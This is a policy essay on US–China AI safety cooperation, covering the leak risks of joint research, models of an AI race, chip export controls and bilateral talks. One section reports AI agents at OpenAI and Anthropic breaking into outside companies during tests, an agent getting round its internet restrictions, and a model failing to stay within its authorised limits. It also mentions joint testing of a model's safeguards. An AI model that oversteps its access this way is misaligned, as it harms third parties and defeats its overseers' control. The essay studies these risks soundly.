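Verification methods let one party confirm another's claim, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. A technique for measuring computing power does not improve the model, and the inspector should learn very little beyond whether the claim is true. The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

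Verification research still has dangers. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also see how the owner guards it, and engineers may need detailed knowledge of a chip to design a meter for it. A dishonest partner could build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws. Working jointly also helps because each government is more likely to trust a meter that its own engineers helped design. But mathematical proofs that a program does what its designers specified don't yet work for language models or complex agents, and chip metering is at an early stage.

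Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a list of what a company should check before it releases a model. They are fairly safe to discuss because they mostly record what both sides already know. American and Chinese officials will need a shared definition of an incident for their new channel. They could also agree on how laboratories should guard a model's weights without describing any particular laboratory's defences.

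The danger with protocols is more commercial than scientific. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards over domestic ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese organisations were largely responsible for getting some standards through the International Telecommunication Union, then used these rules to impose them on foreign companies in China. The researchers consider such abuse the exception.

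Infrastructure, meaning the computers and software that safety researchers use, is riskier to share because it has so many uses. A cluster of chips bought for safety experiments can also train a better model, and a partner who helps write shared software could tamper with it. As the paper argues, a rival would struggle to make secret progress on a computer that both sides can watch, but it could use what it learned there to do secret work on its own computers. The paper treats general testing software, such as Inspect from Britain's institute, as less of a concern.

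Evaluation, which is most of what the network of safety institutes does, is also harder to share with a rival. Evaluators try to get a model's best performance, because a low score may only mean that they prompted it badly. One of their techniques, telling the model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks. Developers have since built that instruction into some of their reasoning models. A Chinese laboratory that learned the next such technique in a joint test could put it straight into a product.

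Other evaluations carry little of this risk. Scientists can jointly study whether models produce false or biased content, or whether a model scored well only because it had seen the test questions in training. Foreign partners are especially useful for testing in several languages.

A joint test of a public Chinese model's safeguards, like the one the American team and the Beijing laboratory might run, falls between these cases. The model is already public, so the partners would expose no secrets about it. But the Americans would reveal how good they are at breaking safeguards. The Beijing laboratory could use what it learned to help repair the model, which is the purpose of the test, or to attack American models with similar weaknesses. The partners could reduce the risk of such attacks by warning the affected companies and giving them time to fix the weaknesses before the partners exchange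 details.

The ranking is based on reasoning, without data on what has leaked from past AI projects. It also leaves out how much good each kind of cooperation would do, so a project could rank as safe and still not be worth the effort.

### What the two countries already agree on

Even a safe joint project needs both governments to be willing. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects that both might want to discuss. They read, in the original languages, 44 documents from American and Chinese government bodies and companies, and labelled each relevant passage by the risks and policies it covered. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people. The two sides overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy, and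 strongly on transparency, meaning how much users can find out about a system and its outputs.

A common standard on what developers should disclose to users would do well on both counts, because both governments have said they care about the subject and the standard would mostly record existing knowledge. But it would do little about loss of control, the risk that worries the scientists who most want cooperation.

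The comparison is dated, because Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024 and Trump has since revoked one of the most important American ones, Biden's order on AI. Documents with similar wording can also have different aims. One of the Chinese texts that call for transparency is the standard companies use to test chatbots for 31 risks, many of them political.

Scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. In April 2025, more than 100 of them met in Singapore with officials and people from companies and civil society. The participants came from 11 countries, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets out research topics on which they broadly agreed. Singapore organised a second meeting, which led to the 2026 edition. It has contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind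 and of their Chinese rivals Alibaba, ByteDance and Ant Group. The contributors write that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what they learn often serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost".

That is too optimistic for some topics in the same document. The contributors want harder tests of AI's ability to attack computer systems, and studies of how much a model helps someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon. They also want researchers to retrain open models for harmful purposes, to find out what criminals could do with them. These are good projects, but few governments would share the details with a rival. Chinese and American scientists can agree that these subjects are important, but they will probably have to study them separately.

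The three works also share contributors, which makes them less independent. Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers. Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on the paper by Bucknall and colleagues and on the 2026 consensus, which cites that paper for the claim that safety research is often a mutual interest. Most of these people already favoured cooperation, so their agreement is weak evidence that cooperation is safe.

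### Methods that make AI both safer and stronger

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method that makes models both safer and much more useful. People compare a model's answers and pick the ones they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce more like them. Developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people also preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

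If a rival had learned RLHF from a joint safety project, it would have gained as much as it would from a large increase in computing power. RLHF is now public, so a joint project can no longer leak it, but one could leak successors that a laboratory has kept secret. The problem is greater with agents. Companies will hesitate to sell agents that ignore instructions, and armies will hesitate to use them, so Americans who help a Chinese laboratory control its agents may remove the main obstacle to deploying them.

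Helping Chinese laboratories control their AI agents could make Americans more or less safe, depending on what the laboratories would do without the help. If they would deploy the agents anyway, Americans are safer when those agents obey their operators, just as they were safer if Soviet bombs had good locks. But if China's armed forces are holding back from using AI because they can't rely on it, the same help could take away an American military advantage. Outsiders know too little about how those forces use AI to tell which is true. A cautious American government would therefore have good reason to keep its best control methods to itself until it feared an accident with Chinese AI more than a stronger Chinese military.

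Tests for weapons knowledge create a different problem, because the questions can reveal some of that knowledge. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, evaluators need to ask about the steps that untrained people get wrong, and anyone who reads the questions learns which steps those are. A laboratory that wanted a model with dangerous abilities could also use the test to measure its progress. Bucknall and colleagues point to early experiments with secure testing systems that keep the questions private. If such a system worked well, American evaluators might test a Chinese model and tell its makers only whether it had passed.

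Secrecy achieves less as capable models become public. The 2026 consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. It also reports that AI now outperforms PhD-level experts on some biology and chemistry benchmarks. A Chinese lab can examine open models itself, so a joint test would teach it less than it would have a few years ago. Test questions written by weapons specialists would still be worth keeping secret.

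### The House committee's evidence

Universities often argue that restricting joint work on basic science is pointless because anyone can read the published results. The House Select Committee replied in its May 2026 report on NASA, *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, that "open publication does not mean equal access to knowledge". A published paper leaves out the failed experiments, tuning and improvised fixes, while a partner in the project may see all of them. The committee adds that basic research sometimes leads to classified military work, so a foreign partner involved from the start could already understand technology that the government later wants to keep secret. It also asks why Chinese institutions are so eager for joint projects if they gain nothing beyond the published papers.

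This is an accurate account of how science works, and it applies to AI. Developers can spend months finding out which training methods fail, and they rarely publish all their findings.

The cases from the House Select Committee on the CCP are less convincing as evidence about AI safety. Its September 2025 report on Pentagon-funded research, *Fox in the Henhouse*, includes a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State University worked on it with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang University. Beihang has close ties to the Chinese military and has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2001. The US Navy, the Army and NASA paid for the research, and the Navy's grant was for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning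 for Swarms of Autonomous Systems".

The Navy had good reason not to want Beihang involved in a project with that title. But the committee doesn't show that Beihang learned anything it couldn't have read in published work. It lists possible military uses, including cyber defence and electronic warfare, but doesn't identify any unpublished method the Chinese researchers obtained or any Chinese weapon that uses one. Mathematicians have studied Markov decision processes since the 1950s, and AI students around the world learn about them.

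The same report has better evidence from materials science. The committee obtained a document, attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, about a 12-year partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. The document credits the partnership with helping China develop materials for advanced weapons and narrow the gap with more advanced countries. It may exaggerate to win credit for the work, but the claim is specific and comes from the side that gained. It supports the committee's point about know-how, at least in a field where much of the skill lies in making things. The case for restricting joint work on training methods is similar, but it doesn't extend to a shared definition of an AI incident, which would teach a partner no technical skills.

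The committee's figures also don't justify a ban on nearly all Chinese partners. The committee found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved Chinese institutions. Only slightly more than half involved China's "defense research and industrial base", even though the committee defines that base broadly. It includes large general universities such as Sun Yat-sen because a Chinese defence agency helps to administer them.

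The committee says in the NASA report that people who want joint research should have to prove its value by explaining what the Chinese partner contributed, why nobody else could have supplied it and what the United States gained. That is a fair demand when taxpayers are paying. Bucknall and colleagues, who didn't study the benefits, don't meet it. The joint test of a Chinese model might not meet it either, because Chinese-speaking researchers in Singapore could probably do much of what the Beijing laboratory would. Verification research meets it more easily, since its purpose is to produce a method that Beijing will accept, and no ally can accept it on Beijing's behalf.

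### What has happened to joint research

American researchers work with Chinese colleagues more than with those of any other country. Bucknall and colleagues report that in AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for Americans and still led in 2022, the last full year in their data. But Americans write most of their AI safety papers without any foreign co-author. Losing the Chinese partnerships would therefore reduce American research only slightly, but it would remove a much larger share of the direct contact between the two countries' safety researchers.

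Those data end well before the restrictions of 2025 and 2026. Congressional investigators have more recent counts, though not for AI alone. Besides the 1,400 papers with Pentagon support, the House Select Committee on China's *Containment Breach* (2025) identified about 4,350 papers from the same two years that had Energy Department support and Chinese research ties. So a lot of joint work continued until at least mid-2025, but a single two-year total doesn't show whether it was rising or falling.

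Co-authorship is also a rough measure of contact. The committee itself would exclude papers with dozens or hundreds of authors, because it's hard to tell from them who worked with whom. That rule would leave out the Singapore Consensus, even though its Chinese and American contributors had to agree on a text.

The best evidence on what a crackdown does comes from medicine. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating scientists it suspected of hiding foreign ties, many of them to China. *The impact of US-China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2024) measured how this affected American scientists more widely. It used publication data from 2010 to 2021 on more than 113,000 scientists to compare those with Chinese co-authors to those with co-authors from other foreign countries. Both groups worked internationally, so a general decline in cross-border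 work should have hurt both.

The scientists with Chinese partners became less productive than the others after 2019. The impact of their work, measured by citations, fell 10%, according to KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster that reported the findings before publication. Still, in 2021 Americans wrote more papers in the medical database PubMed with Chinese scientists than with scientists from any other country. The investigations seem to have made collaboration less productive without ending it.

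*What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary of an earlier version by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that both the United States and China published less in 2019 and 2020, relative to the rest of the world, in the fields that the investigations affected most. If so, the policy didn't simply move research from one rival to the other. In interviews, scientists said they had become reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese partners and had lost talented colleagues and access to laboratories and equipment.

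The pandemic makes the size of the effect uncertain. China kept its borders almost closed from March 2020 until after the study period, which would have hurt scientists with Chinese partners more than those with partners in Germany, for example. The decline began before the borders closed, so the pandemic can't explain all of it.

Other evidence suggests that some researchers stay away altogether. Chemistry World's *US–China tensions appear to be damaging countries’ science, analysis finds* reports on a study of the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese espionage that ended in 2022. The study found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. KTVZ describes a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, many of whom had considered leaving the country or no longer applying for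 federal grants. Neither result is specific to AI, and many scientists who consider such changes may not make them.

Some projects with Chinese partners may lose support even where no rule forbids them. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked American policymakers and scientists to judge research proposals that were identical except that a key partner was in either China or Germany. Both groups were less likely to support the proposals with a partner in China and more likely to attach conditions to them. The difference was similar across scientific fields and appeared among Asian scientists too. This was an experiment, so the effect on real grants could be larger or smaller.

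None of these studies isolates an effect on AI safety research. The NIH results cover life scientists before 2022, who often need a partner's patients, samples or equipment. An AI safety researcher can download a Chinese model and work alone, so she may lose less when a partnership ends. But the newer rules could end more partnerships, because they forbid whole categories of grant-funded work, whereas the NIH investigated individuals.

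Researchers could measure the effect of the restrictions by comparing AI safety teams that depend on federal grants with similar privately funded teams, before and after the rules changed. If the restrictions discourage collaboration, the number of papers with Chinese co-authors should fall faster among the federally funded teams. Measuring this will take time because many papers published in 2026 report work that began before the newest bans.

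## Does the US retreat make a dangerous race more likely?

Losing some joint papers would matter much less than a race in which laboratories in both countries cut their safety work to get ahead. A simple mathematical model from 2013 helps explain how US policy could prevent or help cause such a race.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If a team wins with a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

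A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the team minds the rival winning. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader would like to take every precaution, but if it is too careful, the other team can overtake it by being reckless. The limit on the leader's caution follows in four steps:

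1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only with a safety level just below *s* − *D*.
2. By winning that way, the laggard can expect a payoff of about *s* − *D*, which is the chance that its AI works.
3. By letting the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the laggard then gets 1 − *e*.
4. The laggard therefore holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

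The leader chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, the highest at which the laggard still holds back, so the chance of disaster is 1 − *D*/*e*. If *D* is at least *e*, the leader can take complete precautions.

With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4 and expect a payoff of almost 0.4. Letting the leader win would give the laggard only 0.3, so the laggard would overtake.

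| Change | Lead (*D*) | Hostility (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Double the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Halve the hostility | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Raise both by half | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has measured *D* or *e* for the United States and China.

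People who want to keep the American lead can cite the second row, and people who want cooperation can cite the third. The last row complicates both arguments, because many policies change the lead and the hostility together. If chip controls made the American lead 50% longer but also made China 50% more hostile to an American victory, they would not improve safety.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams are equally hostile to each other, but when there are two teams, only the hostility of the one that is behind affects the result. If China is behind, the danger depends on how bad Chinese leaders think an American victory would be, and much less on what Americans think of China. The White House's stated goal of dominance gives Chinese leaders reason to think it would be very bad. An insult in a speech probably matters less, unless it changes what they think the United States would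 do after winning.

### What rivals know about each other

In the model, knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Suppose there are two teams with hostility of 0.5, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give a 50% chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own, 67% if every team's capability is public, and 78% if each team knows only its own.

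Complete ignorance is always the safest case in the model, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when it most needs to cut corners. Teams that discover they are nearly level have the strongest reason to cut them. Which of the other two cases is worse depends on how hostile the teams are to each other and how much capability matters compared with risk-taking.

False beliefs about a rival can also be dangerous. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) notes that a country may invest too much in capability and too little in safety if it overestimates its rival. But a country that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

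This is a weak argument for leaving international forums, because they deal mostly with dangers and precautions. Governments learn more about who is ahead from public rankings and tests such as CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models. The model also leaves out agreements between the teams. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust such agreements need.

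### When safer technology invites more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, raises a different problem for cooperation. It models states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. If the states are not yet using the riskiest versions, making those versions safer may do less good than expected, or even do harm, because the states become more willing to use them.

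Suppose a government has a weak AI system with a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a strong one with a 25% chance, and it uses the weak one because the strong one is too dangerous. Scientists then reduce the strong system's risk to 15%, and the government decides that this is worth accepting. The technology has become safer, but the danger has tripled. (The percentages are invented.)

Safety research alone may only make a dangerous system look acceptable. This risk applies to domestic research as much as to joint research with China, so it isn't an argument for the US retreat. It is a reason to combine research with agreed limits on use. Once rivals are using their riskiest systems anyway, making those systems safer is much more likely to help.

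Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that a longer lead isn't always safer. When the rivals are moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a very hostile laggard that is close behind will use it even while behind, and in that case the risk to both falls if the laggard catches up. If China fears an American victory, a small American lead could be the most dangerous of these situations.

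People seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also adjusted their choices in response to their opponent's earlier ones. A government has more to lose than a volunteer in a game, but the result suggests that the models don't apply only to perfectly rational players.

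Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that both sides sometimes have enough reason to keep such a deal without anyone enforcing it. Current US policy leaves little room for this, since chip controls and research bans withhold much of what the United States might offer.

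### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the premises of people who want the United States to race. They assume that the first country to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous, even for the country in the lead.

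China would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded, a danger central to theories of deterrence by sabotage. Good security wouldn't solve this, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't keep up by stealing the work.

Loss of control would also be more likely. Rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in ability, which would leave the least time to work out how to control the system. Finally, the few people in charge of a system that could defeat China's armed forces could also overpower everyone else in the United States, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

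Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries in this position face a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none. Each country therefore does best to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it doesn't. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice whatever the other country does, so promises to hold back are much less useful.

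They give another example that shows how much depends on expectations. Suppose the US government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. It will go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%. But if inspections could bring the chance of China building one below 10%, the same government, with the same values, would hold back.

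American policy can also change that second figure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races to build AI as capable as people, its opponents become more likely to race too. If so, a US government that speeds up because it fears China will race may make China more likely to do so.

The argument is weaker against the policy Washington mostly says it is following. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from an effort to keep a general lead in technology, and selling American AI abroad is part of the latter. The trust dilemma also exists only if leaders believe a race could end in disaster. Trump has called the danger of AI taking over "a hoax", and if he means that, he will see little to gain from both countries holding back.

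### How long the American lead is

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index of AI capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The best estimates of how far Chinese models lag come from Epoch and from the American and British testing bodies, CAISI and the AI Security Institute (AISI). Their figures differ partly because they measure different things. AISI's figures come from its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

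| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on its index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on the same index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against earlier closed models, on hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 against leading American models, on nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |

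Two of these rows compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. But both models in AISI's study are Chinese, so its result is relevant to the American lead, at least in hacking.

AISI found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old American model on short hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lead in hacking seems to have shrunk. But the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since made unusually large advances, and AISI could not say whether open models would repeat them.

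A few weeks after GLM-5.2, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (the visible part of websites and apps). But The Decoder reported that in joint tests by CAISI and AISI, it was far behind the leading American models at attacking computer systems. CAISI based its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so that comparison has a wide margin of error.

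Public rankings can make the gap look almost closed. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported a difference of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), that figure comes from Arena, a site that ranks models by which answers people prefer. People may like two models' answers about equally even if only one of the models can break into a well-defended network.

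Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the US lead may also grow again, reaching nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is therefore four to nine months, less than the one-year lead Trump described to CBS.

Converting these months into the race model's terms requires knowing how much time a laboratory could save by dropping all its precautions. If it would save 14 months, a seven-month lead is *D* = 0.5, and with hostility of 0.5 the leader could be completely safe. If it would save nearly three years, the same lead is only *D* = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is again 60%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so we can't tell from the lead in months alone whether it is long enough.

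The US lead over China may also be the wrong lead to measure, since American companies are racing each other too. OpenAI may be seven months ahead of Moonshot but only weeks ahead of Anthropic, and in the model a team's safety depends on its lead over the next-best team. More competitors also make a close finish more likely. When every team's capability is public, going from two teams to five in the earlier example raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. OpenAI and Anthropic may fear each other's success much less than either fears China's, which would offset some of this added risk.

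Even a long lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. The teams in the model do this automatically, but governments may not. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks anxiety about China comes more from impressions of its overall strength than from measurements of its AI models. If no lead ever feels long enough, a longer one will only postpone the safety work it was supposed to make possible.

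When he advised Trump, David Sacks treated the US lead as a reason to hurry. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States was six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

### What the chip controls have done

The main American tool for keeping the lead is export controls, which predate the retreat. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Chinese companies could still rent the chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also described a huge expansion of data centres in Malaysia, much of it for Chinese companies.

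That month Biden's officials issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled chip exports to most of the world, as well as exports of model weights. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and later allowed some sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China.

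On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department addressed rented chips again, with a rule on overseas data centres. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit also covers chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such customers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and a frontier developer uses many times that number.

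The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Recipients headquartered in the US are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Officials will decide licences case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule isn't a complete ban. The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

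The older controls seem to have limited China's computing power far more than the quality of its models. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but that its models are only six and a half months ahead. Heffernan cites a rough estimate by the think tank IFP that the same advantage in computing power would give the United States a lead of about 13 months if Chinese companies did not distil American models. If that is about right, distillation has cut the American lead by about half.

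Supporters of export controls can fairly reply that there might be no lead without them. No one can observe how China would have developed AI without the controls, so the size of their effect on *D* remains uncertain.

The effect of the export controls on hostility is even harder to judge. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that it is preparing for a long contest. But China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, so the controls can explain only part of that reluctance.

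The latest rule shows American officials weighing the US lead in AI against relations with China. Katten reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Treasury Secretary Bessent had offered China an exchange on AI safety six days earlier. The Commerce Department released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he was due to meet Xi that Thursday, according to bdnews24's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

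The Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. In the model's terms, Lutnick may have accepted a shorter lead to keep hostility down.

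### Pauses and promises at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies' own decisions can show whether competition makes them less careful. The clearest example is a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company thinks its models need. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

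Anthropic's policy now closely resembles the formula *D*/*e*, because how careful the company will be depends on how far ahead it is. But the competitor need not be Chinese. The change came 12 days after the United States voted against the UN panel's members, but there is no evidence that the two are connected.

A few months later, both leading companies slowed parts of their work anyway. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside companies during tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

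OpenAI went further in September, after another agent got round its internet restrictions. The company said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models used software tools, and resume only when it was confident in new safeguards. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

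The companies took these steps soon after Kimi K3 alarmed the American industry, so fear of China doesn't always prevent a pause. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that American companies had justified their speed by citing competition with China, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI came to support some kind of slowdown after a series of disturbing incidents. It adds that neither government seemed willing to follow them.

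Still, these pauses were mostly short or partial, and they followed accidents that the companies could hardly ignore. A company that has just broken into someone else's network also has legal and commercial reasons to look careful. An American company with a lead of several months over China can pause for a few weeks and stay ahead. It is not yet known whether one would pause long enough to lose that lead. Qian quotes Amodei as writing that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. Outsiders know much less about how Chinese laboratories make such decisions.

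### Telling the causes apart

The US retreat from international forums has coincided with tighter chip controls, talk of dominance and fierce competition between companies, and critics who blame the retreat for the race often don't separate it from these other developments. The chip controls began more than two years before Trump returned to office, and American companies were already racing each other by then. The forums that the United States has opposed since his return never limited anyone's AI development, so opposing them did not let any laboratory go faster.

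The retreat could still make a race worse by changing what Chinese leaders expect. Because the US rejects all global governance of AI, they have less reason to believe it would hold back if they did, and in a trust dilemma that belief can decide whether a country races. An American victory may also look worse to them, since the US has already said it will accept no outside rules.

The US retreat could also make a dangerous race more likely by increasing secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public. Fewer shared reports and projects would probably add to the secrecy. All these effects are plausible, but so far there is little direct evidence for any of them.

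Each cause should have different observable effects, and the most useful one to track would be how long laboratories test a finished model before releasing it.

| Possible cause | Part of the model it changes | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing or leaving forums | China's hostility, and its belief that the US would hold back | Chinese laboratories test less after a US withdrawal, when chip rules and rival models have not changed |
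| Chip controls | The US lead and China's hostility | Chinese laboratories that lose access to chips cut testing more than those that don't |
| Hostile language | China's hostility | Chinese plans or spending change after a speech that brought no new policy |
| Rivalry between companies | The number of teams and the gap between the top two | American laboratories cut testing after any rival's release, whether it is American or Chinese |

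Most of this is hard to observe, because companies rarely publish how long they test and can call almost anything a test. Chinese officials could also cite an American withdrawal as the reason for something they had already decided to do. If a later president endorsed the International AI Safety Report without changing the chip controls, researchers could learn more by looking for any effect on Chinese laboratories.

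The new rule on data centres may provide a test sooner. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so some of those companies could lose rented chips from about February 2027. Others rely on chips inside China and should lose much less. If the companies that rented abroad start testing their models less before release, that would be evidence that the controls make the race more dangerous. If they only release their models later, the controls will have lengthened the American lead without reducing testing.

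## Can direct US–China talks replace wider cooperation?

In 2026 the Trump administration talked directly with Beijing about AI while tightening its chip rules. By early December the talks had produced a dialogue, an agreement to set up an incident channel, and a pledge on military AI that appears in no published text.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed to create a Board of Trade, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). That month, Bessent said the governments were also discussing AI guardrails, but they held no formal dialogue on AI until September.

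On 20 September, four days before Xi arrived at the White House, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing most wants to reopen. Xinhua's account mentioned AI but not the American proposal.

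China's Commerce Ministry said later that week that He and Bessent had held their first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to National Business Daily. Including AI in the trade talks puts it before senior officials and gives it a regular place on the agenda. But a tariff dispute could halt the AI dialogue, and its two leaders specialize in finance and trade.

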